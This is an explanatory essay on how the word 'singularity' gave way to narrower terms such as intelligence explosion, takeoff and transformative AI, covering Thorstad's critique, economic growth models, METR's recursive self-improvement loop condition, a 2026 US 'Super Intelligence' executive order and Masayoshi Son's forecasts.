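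In a 2011 article that Walsh quotes, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the more deeply they understand a natural system. They expected this to slow progress towards understanding the mind. Walsh extends the idea to machines that improve themselves. Each step may be harder than the last, so even exponential growth in the machines' abilities might not keep up with the difficulty.

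The complexity brake is a sound objection to Kurzweil's plan to learn how each region of the brain works, but the language models of the 2020s did not depend on that knowledge. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined most fully whether the brake also applies to improving those models.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing rapidly until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He cites the human population as one example of rapid growth that did not last. He considers the claim that such growth would be sustained extraordinary, and thinks it needs correspondingly strong evidence.

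Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put much more effort into research as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so using machines as researchers would not remove it.

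The chip figures count heavily against Solomonoff's equations. If the doubling time shrank in proportion to the growth of the research community, an eighteenfold increase in effort should have cut it from two years to about six weeks, but it hardly changed.

But the same figures are weaker evidence against an explosion in general. Over those 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while the research needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold. If machines did the research, and their number rose with the computing power available, the supply of researchers could grow far faster than the difficulty of the problems. Diminishing returns therefore slow the process but do not necessarily stop it. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the return on reinvested intelligence as the central issue, and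 economists have since built models of it.

Thorstad next argues that bottlenecks would limit how fast machines could improve themselves. If engineers can speed up only the parts of a program that take nine tenths of its running time, the program will never run more than ten times faster, however fast those parts become. Self-improving machines would also depend on mines, power stations and chip factories, which take time to build. The size of atoms and the heat that chips produce set further limits.

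Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* suggests how growth might get past some of these obstacles. It separates the loops of improvement in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, mainly the time needed to train new models, and the production loop has the longest, because new factories must be built. If better software alone could not sustain the acceleration, better chip technology might make up the difference, and then greater production. On this account, a bottleneck could delay an explosion without preventing it. An explosion that depended on new factories would be much slower than one confined to software, giving people more time to notice it.

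Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

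The chess result depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, while a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. If a player gains points at a steady rate, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and these odds are one, although it is far from obvious that a player with ten times the odds is ten times as intelligent. The argument cannot establish that intelligence grows linearly until someone justifies the choice of scale.

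Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is stronger. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says Turing was only slightly better at designing things, yet produced the computer, while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes several plausible ways to improve an AI but, he argues, gives too little reason to expect the improvements to continue for long enough.

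Thorstad was still making this case in an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He urged people to concentrate on present problems such as poverty and disease.

However, Chalmers's argument requires less growth than Thorstad's criticism suggests. Chalmers says that the proportionality thesis need only hold for long enough to produce superintelligence, and he gives a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold. Reaching it would take fewer than seven doublings, or about twenty years at one doubling every three years, which counts as "soon" by Chalmers's definition. Thorstad considers a similar case, in which intelligence doubles every two years and grows a thousandfold in twenty, and says that such growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. They therefore disagree partly about how fast growth must be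 to count as an explosion, and partly about whether the seven doublings would happen at all. Chalmers's single example from the 1930s and 1940s is not enough to show that they would.

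## Researchers and governments choose other words, 2012 to 2026

Chalmers used "singularity" in his title, but his argument was about an intelligence explosion. By the time Thorstad replied in 2024, many of the researchers who took the idea seriously had replaced the word with several narrower terms, each covering one part of the older idea.

### The Singularity Institute changes its name

The Singularity Institute, the organisation most closely tied to the word, was among the first to drop it. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the institute, together with the institute's name and web domain. The next month the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name when it sold the Summit, so that people would not confuse it with the university.

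The stated reason was therefore branding, not the word's vagueness. When it chose a new name, the institute had done market research, and MIRI's *Greetings From The Executive Director* reported that researchers could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". Scientists can study machine intelligence without expecting a singularity, but joining a Singularity Institute would seem like taking a side. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Luke Muehlhauser, the director, also changed the title of his online book from *Facing the Singularity* to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*.

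Even the institute's followers did not all use "singularity" in the same sense. When readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the institute's new name under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one asked whether there was another "snappy term" for the idea that exponential improvement in many technologies would bring very big changes. That is Kurzweil's accelerating change, whereas Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the intelligence explosion.

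### Bostrom's reason

Unlike the institute, Nick Bostrom explained why he avoided the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used it confusedly in many different senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms.

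An author can deal with vagueness by stating a definition, as Chalmers did, but the word's connotations are harder to remove because readers bring them whatever the definition. They were a particular problem for Bostrom, whose book is largely about how superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. In 1998 he asked Vinge what "singularity" would cover if only part of the scenario came true, and in 2014 he stopped using the word.

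### The replacements

| Term | Origin | Definition | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | A rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines | The feedback loop | Any claim that the result is infinite or unforeseeable |
| Superintelligence | An older word, which Bostrom defined in 1998 and again in 2014 | An intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | The level of ability | How the intellect arises, and how quickly |
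| AGI | Mark Gubrud, 1997 | AI that rivals the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation | Human-level breadth | Everything beyond the human level |
| Takeoff | Futurist email lists of the 1990s; Bostrom set thresholds in 2014 | The rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | The speed | What causes the rise |
| Transformative AI | Open Philanthropy, 2016 | AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | The size of the effect | The machines' intelligence, the speed and the feedback loop |

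Gubrud was writing about nanotechnology and war, and he wanted a name for machines that could do the work of soldiers, engineers and factory hands. The term attracted little notice until the early 2000s, when the AI researcher Shane Legg independently suggested it to his colleague Ben Goertzel as a book title. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a different test, describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could pass this test and still be unable to raise a child or command a platoon, so two people who agree about what machines can do may disagree about whether AGI exists.

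Bostrom's account of takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult and ends when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He called a takeoff slow if this took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. For the speed he proposed the equation

dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", meaning the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the machine does nearly all the work on itself, so that O is proportional to I. Three simple assumptions about R then give very different futures:

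- If R stays constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI and intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R rises in proportion to I, it becomes dI/dt = k and intelligence climbs at a steady rate, with no runaway.
- If R falls in proportion as I rises, it becomes dI/dt = kI², and the formula has a finite-time singularity.

In these terms, Thorstad's point that good ideas become harder to find is a claim that R rises. The equation lets both sides state their disagreement without the word "singularity", which now describes only the last case, but it does not settle who is right. Like the equations in earlier models, it needs a unit of intelligence that nobody has.

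Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, avoided that problem in 2018 by measuring takeoff in world economic output. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This differs greatly from Bostrom's definition. A three-year rise from human-level AI to superintelligence is moderate by Bostrom's thresholds but could easily be part of a slow takeoff by Christiano's.

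Even hyperbolic growth counts as slow on Christiano's definition. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the singularity. The four-year doubling therefore starts eight years before the singularity and ends four years before it. The first one-year doubling starts two years before the singularity. A person who predicts a "slow takeoff" may be describing a curve that reaches infinity within the decade.

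### Transformative AI without a singularity

Holden Karnofsky introduced "transformative AI" in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He wanted a term that would cover systems with large effects even if they lacked many human abilities. Besides the rough definition in the table, he gave three more detailed tests, any of which would be enough:

1. AI can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of the required size.
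2. AI can do, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide.
3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Suppose that by 2050 machines can do 60 percent of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016, at about the same cost as human workers. Each machine can do only one kind of job. The one that drives lorries cannot keep accounts, and none does its job better than a competent person. Human engineers designed all of them over more than thirty years.

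This easily passes Karnofsky's second test. It is not a singularity in Vinge's sense, because nobody has created anything more intelligent than a person. The economy might be more intelligent than any individual, but so are the large companies in Damien Sullivan's example. There has also been no intelligence explosion and no AGI. An economist writing in 2035 could have foreseen much of the outcome by noting which trades machines had already learned.

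Karnofsky's definition also has a weakness. The rough version concerns effects, which people can confirm only afterwards. "Industrial revolution" became a common phrase in English only in the 1880s, about a century after the change began. The second test concerns what machines can do, so people could apply it sooner, but it can give a different answer. Under that test, the machines in the example would still count as transformative even if governments banned them and no transition took place.

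Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, who study the effects of AI, complained in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers used "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed keeping the word for changes like the arrival of electricity, and using "radically transformative" for changes like the industrial revolution. On their scale, AI that fits Karnofsky's definition of "transformative" would be "radically transformative".

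### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

By 2026 the leading laboratories mostly used terms that name a mechanism. A paper published in September that year by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, uses "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". With such terms, an outsider can at least ask how much an older system contributed to the work on a new one, and whether the work went faster as a result. "Recursive self-improvement" is still loose, since it can describe engineers who use AI to write code as well as a closed loop with no people in it.

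The US government, meanwhile, made the fairly precise term "super intelligence" much less precise by applying it to AI in general. On 23 September, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) noted that President Trump was trying to rebrand AI with a name that was already a term of art. Six days later, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change statutes or older documents.

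The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This probably includes spam filters and software that recommends films, neither of which exceeds human ability in virtually all domains of interest.

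This definition does not fit the order's argument for the change, which is that today's most advanced systems far surpass what people imagined when the field got its name. That might justify a new name for those systems, but the order also applies it to less advanced ones. The order also calls for the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a legal definition that reflects the capabilities of the advanced systems. The present definition is therefore a placeholder, and only Congress could write a new one into law.

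Trump's own explanation was about how the word sounds, and Bostrom had likewise dropped a word because of its connotations. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying that "super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". In Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* he objects that "artificial" suggests something fake. Hindustan Times reports that the aim was to improve public opinion of the technology, and cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

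On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. According to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the two-page accord uses the new term only in its title, so it contains no definition. The passage on who should adopt the controls refers instead to companies "training and deploying frontier models". The lack of a definition does little harm to the commitments, since none of them depends on whether a model is superintelligent. But the title is misleading to anyone who knows the older meaning, which Meta used in 2025 when it named a research division after the superintelligence it hoped to build.

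The new vocabulary spread abroad within a week. On 4 October Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, launched the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, a declaration about using AI in research. It describes robotic laboratories that would run hundreds of experiments at once. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, reports that the declaration never uses the words "artificial intelligence" and that seventeen countries endorsed it, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria, Cyprus and the United Kingdom.

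It is unclear whether the declaration defines "super intelligence". The definition in Trump's order applies only to that order, so the other governments cannot simply rely on it. Kratsios launched the declaration five days into the 60 he had been given to draft the new American definition. If the declaration has no definition of its own, the seven European governments endorsed the term before its main sponsor had decided what it should mean.

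Other American politicians kept the older meaning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, which they treat as one type of AI, and to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the order's definition, the ban would also cover spam filters.

The order has little force outside the government. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. Trump has gone further in public, writing on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

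The 60 days ran out on 28 November, and no draft definition appears to have become public by then. That day Trump announced that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). The SEC polices what companies tell investors, and in 2024 it fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. If Atkins makes the term mandatory, companies might have to describe even route-planning software to their shareholders as super intelligence.

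## Economists look for a singularity in growth, 2008 to 2026

While researchers and governments were choosing other words, several economists kept "singularity" and tied it to figures that statisticians already collect, such as output, wages and investment. Because economic output has a unit of measurement, which intelligence lacks, economists can say how fast growth would have to be to count as a singularity and check how far the economy is from that rate.

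### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who had questioned Vinge's version of the idea in 1998, set out his own version in 2008 in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by very rapid and uneven change. By this definition there have already been at least two, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

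Hanson divides history into eras, or growth modes. The economy doubles at a fixed interval within each era, and that interval shrinks suddenly from one era to the next.

| Era | Doubling time | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60-fold |

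If the next jump is of a similar size, between 60-fold and 250-fold, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The article gives "a week to a month", but a doubling time of one week would need a jump of nearly 800-fold, far larger than either earlier jump. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, Hanson expects output to start doubling every year within three years of the first clear break with the trend. Growth within each mode is exponential, so output never becomes infinite in his account.

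The range from 60 to 250 is based on only two ratios. Hanson suggests two earlier eras, for the growth of brains and of the universe, but calls them very speculative. The ratios also depend on what one measures. World population took more than 30 years to double even at its fastest, so the industrial jump would be less than 30-fold if measured by population alone. Measuring output is reasonable for the modern era, because living standards have risen so much, but it doubles the size of the jump.

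The timing is even less certain. If every era contains about as many doublings as the last two, the next jump is overdue. If the era of brain growth, with 16 doublings, is the right comparison, Hanson's estimate for the jump is around 2075. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had argued instead from the supply of investment, and expected fast growth in roughly a century and a half.

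The record may not even have steps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson found that three exponential modes describe world output since two million BC reasonably well. Von Foerster's single hyperbola also fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates. If growth comes in steps, another long period of steady growth would follow the next jump, whereas on a hyperbola growth would go to infinity. The early figures are too rough for anyone to choose between the two.

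Hanson looks for the cause in an invention that could replace human workers, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. His best guess is software that copies scanned human brains. Employers could then produce trained workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth. The rest of a 60-fold jump would have to come from the falling cost of computers and from the extra money a faster-growing economy would spend on improving them. None of this requires a machine more intelligent than a person, so Hanson's singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion.

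### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, asked whether the figures showed any sign of a singularity. He circulated a first draft in 2015, and a journal published the final version in 2021. The results below come from the revision of January 2017, Nordhaus (2017), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

By his estimate, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. Cheaper computation does not necessarily speed up the whole economy, since people also need food and factories also need labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily firms can use information in place of these other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

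Suppose the price of information halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much information per worker, and their spending on it rises by 19 percent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use about 1.7 times as much, and relative spending falls by 13 percent. So as computing keeps getting cheaper, it gradually comes to make up most of the economy if the elasticity is above 1, but if the elasticity is below 1, its share shrinks until further progress in computers hardly matters.

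Nordhaus counts growth of more than 20 percent a year as a singularity. He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital, such as computers and software, that improves by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80 because total output is growing so quickly.

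From this model he derived six tests and applied them mainly to American data.

| Test | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1? | About 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Between 1890 and 2014 it peaked in the 1950s, and it was about 1 percent a year after 2000 | Negative |
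| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, though the share of computer equipment fell in the latest period | Positive |
| Are official statistics hiding rapid progress? | Productivity did not soar in the industries that use computers, as it should have if so | Negative |

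Even the positive results put the singularity far in the future. In the simulation, growth reaches 20 percent when capital takes about 80 percent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, the United States would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The fifth test gives a date more than a century ahead. Nordhaus cautions that economists do not know why capital's share rose, and that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise.

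He also looked at consumers, using spending on 89 types of goods and services since 1929. Growth would speed up if people spent a rising share of their money on the products whose prices fell fastest. That share instead fell slightly, which slowed growth in consumption by about 0.1 percent a year.

The negative results are weak evidence against Good's argument. Hanson's reply, *Failed Singularity Model*, points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The acceleration comes entirely from firms switching to computers. Nordhaus acknowledges that growth would work differently if research sped up further research. A laboratory could be close to building a self-improving machine while capital's share of income stayed flat. The productivity test is the most general of the six, because any singularity in growth must eventually appear in productivity,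 but Nordhaus's data end in 2014, before large language models.

### Two kinds of explosion

In a paper first presented in 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two possible meanings of "singularity" for economic growth, which they called Type I and Type II growth explosions. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the field by Trammell and Korinek, uses the same terms.

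In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. Nordhaus's simulation is an example. If growth starts at 5 percent a year and the rate doubles every seven years, it reaches 640 percent after 49 years and can keep doubling forever without output becoming infinite.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a simple model from the 2017 paper, in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on the capability it already has. If A is capability, one can write this as

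dA/dt = kA^φ.

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.05, growth begins at 5 percent a year. If φ is 0.5, each improvement is harder to make than the last, and growth has fallen to 0.5 percent a year by the time capability has risen a hundredfold. If φ is 1, growth stays at 5 percent. If φ is 1.5, growth reaches 50 percent a year at the same level of capability, and A becomes infinite in year 40, as in the hyperbolic case. Good took for granted that φ would be large enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

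No real economy could follow either type to the end, but the distinction helps in judging forecasts. Only a Type II formula reaches infinity at a specific date, so anyone who calculates such a date must be assuming that φ is above 1.

### One task that machines cannot do

An example from Nordhaus shows why an economy that automates everything is very different from one that automates nearly everything. Going from two pilots to one doubles an aircraft's output per pilot, and going from one to none makes it infinite.

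This is also the main theme of Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the published version of the 2017 paper. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of costs as everything else gets cheaper. They conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

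In a simple example, making a product takes 100 tasks of one hour each. Machines take over 99 of them and become 30 percent faster every year, but the last task always takes a person an hour. After ten years, making the product takes about eight hours instead of 100, so output is 12 times as high. After 20 years it is 66 times as high, and after 30 years 96 times. It can never reach 100 times, however fast the machines become. If the person also becomes 2 percent faster each year, long-run growth settles at 2 percent.

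So the one remaining task eventually limits how fast output grows, but only after a boom in which output grows by about 28 percent a year for a decade. The size of the boom depends on how much work is left for people. If machines could do only half the tasks, output could at most double.

Charles Jones returned to the subject in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, but Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence would raise it. He expects the acceleration to be slowed by "weak links", the parts of production that improve more slowly than the rest and limit total output. For example, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

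### How fast is explosive?

"Explosive growth" has a more exact meaning than "singularity". In his 2021 report "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?", Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used the term to mean growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Paul Christiano's takeoff test is also based on growth in world output, and depends on whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

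| Benchmark | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy in recent years | about 3% | about 23 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus's singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |
| Hanson's next mode | 16-fold or more | 3 weeks to 3 months |

Hanson's next growth mode would be far faster than the others. Yet the transition to it could almost count as slow on Christiano's test, because output would roughly double during the three years in which growth was speeding up. Explosive growth need not involve a mathematical singularity, since steady growth of 30 percent a year is only exponential.

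Some writers use the economic meaning without a threshold. The economics commentator James Pethokoukis, in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026), defines the singularity as growth so fast that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble". This definition is harder to test than a threshold such as 30 percent growth, because economists could disagree for years about whether their intuitions had crumbled.

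### The loop condition

Growth statistics can show an explosion in growth only after it has begun, so research in 2025 and 2026 focused on the process that might start one, in which AI speeds up research on AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this loop would have to be to cause an explosion. Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

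Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, a laboratory can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Higher efficiency makes models more capable, which helps researchers find further improvements. But each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. The loop condition combines these effects in one number, the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. This number has the same role as φ in the simple model. If it is above 1, growth accelerates by itself.

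The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | Loop strength 0.8 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

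At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. At 0.8, the loop fails the condition and gradually slows, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 20 years without any new researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call the case above 1 "self-sustaining acceleration". They use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is more than Good's phrase implied. They also avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it in conflicting ways, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026).

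### Is the loop strong enough?

To test the condition against data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three factors, which must exceed 1:

1. The growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this factor is 1.
2. The extra research effort that comes from a more capable model. Nobody has measured this properly.
3. The extra capability that comes from higher efficiency. They put this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In practice, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

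The second factor must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index must bring more than about 15 percent more research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger.

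The engineers probably overestimate their own productivity, which supports this conclusion. But 9 percent is an average over about a year and a half. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, each of those last five points raised it by 15 percent, which is right at the threshold.

The first factor is just as uncertain. The estimate of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of one stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, which puts the gain from all stages at tenfold a year. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the observed 9 percent would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total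 research effort is growing faster than threefold as a result, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. If AI improves only one of two steps in training a model, the other step eventually takes up nearly all the computing, as the last human task did in the example of the 100 tasks. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit first.

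Money might make up for a weak loop inside the laboratory, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce more capable models. The calibration leaves out these economic loops, partly because they are slower. On the figures above, the loop inside the laboratory comes to about 0.6, so economic loops worth more than 0.4 would carry the total past 1. According to World Commerce Review, the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. But investors, not customers, have funded most of the laboratories' spending, so this growth depends on investors' expectations as well as on what the models can earn.

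Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might barely change the wider economy. Machines learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and may remain much weaker at messier work. A 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Nordhaus's productivity test could therefore stay negative for some time after the acceleration in AI research had become self-sustaining.

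## Masayoshi Son's use of the word, 2017 to 2026

Masayoshi Son used the word "singularity" to explain how he invested tens of billions of dollars. He founded SoftBank in 1981 to distribute personal computer software in Japan, and later turned it into a telecoms company and then a holding company that buys stakes in technology firms. His forecasts are loose, and the figures in them have changed meaning over the years. But the forecasts affect which companies get money and how much.

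### From "brain computer" to "singularity"

In *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision*, Son (2010) told shareholders that the company would help create a "brain computer" that would gather its own data and devise its own algorithms. SoftBank's written version of the talk includes the word "super-intelligence" but not "singularity". Son said the company differed from futurists because it works "to turn our vision into reality".

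In his argument, Son treated each brain cell as a switch, like a transistor. He put the number of cells in the human cerebrum at about 30 billion and expected a single chip to hold more transistors than that by 2018. This was a good forecast. Nvidia's largest chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017, and its successor had 54 billion in 2020. But machines did not overtake people when chips passed 30 billion transistors. A brain cell has thousands of connections of varying strength, so it does far more than a transistor.

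Son also expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow a millionfold between 2010 and 2040. That requires the number to double every 18 months, which would have taken it past 30 billion in 2015. His date of 2018 for passing 30 billion implies slower growth, less than 6,000-fold over the 30 years.

SoftBank was using the word "singularity" in its presentations by 30 July 2015, when its slides showed the word above the Japanese term *gijutsuteki tokuiten*, "technological singular point" (SoftBank, 2015). The same presentation gave the price of hiring Pepper, the company's humanoid robot, as 55,000 yen a month. In a presentation that November, SoftBank explained the singularity as "The day computer exceeds human" (SoftBank, 2015).

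That is also the common understanding in Japan. *Tokuiten* is a technical word from mathematics and physics, so people often use the English loanword, *shingyurariti*, for the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. Popular accounts also speak of the "2045 problem", after Kurzweil's date. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda's book on the subject has a subtitle that means "the day computers surpass humankind". In this sense, AI surpassing human intelligence would be a singularity even if machines improved slowly, without designing their own successors, and everyone expected it.

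### The speeches of 2016 and 2017

In October 2016, a month after buying the British chip designer Arm, Son told reporters that the singularity was his biggest long-term theme. He defined it as the point when "a computer superintelligence would surpass the human brain" and expected it within 30 years, according to GamesBeat's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn’t enough*. VentureBeat covered the same session but gave a much more demanding definition, the day machines exceed all human intelligence combined.

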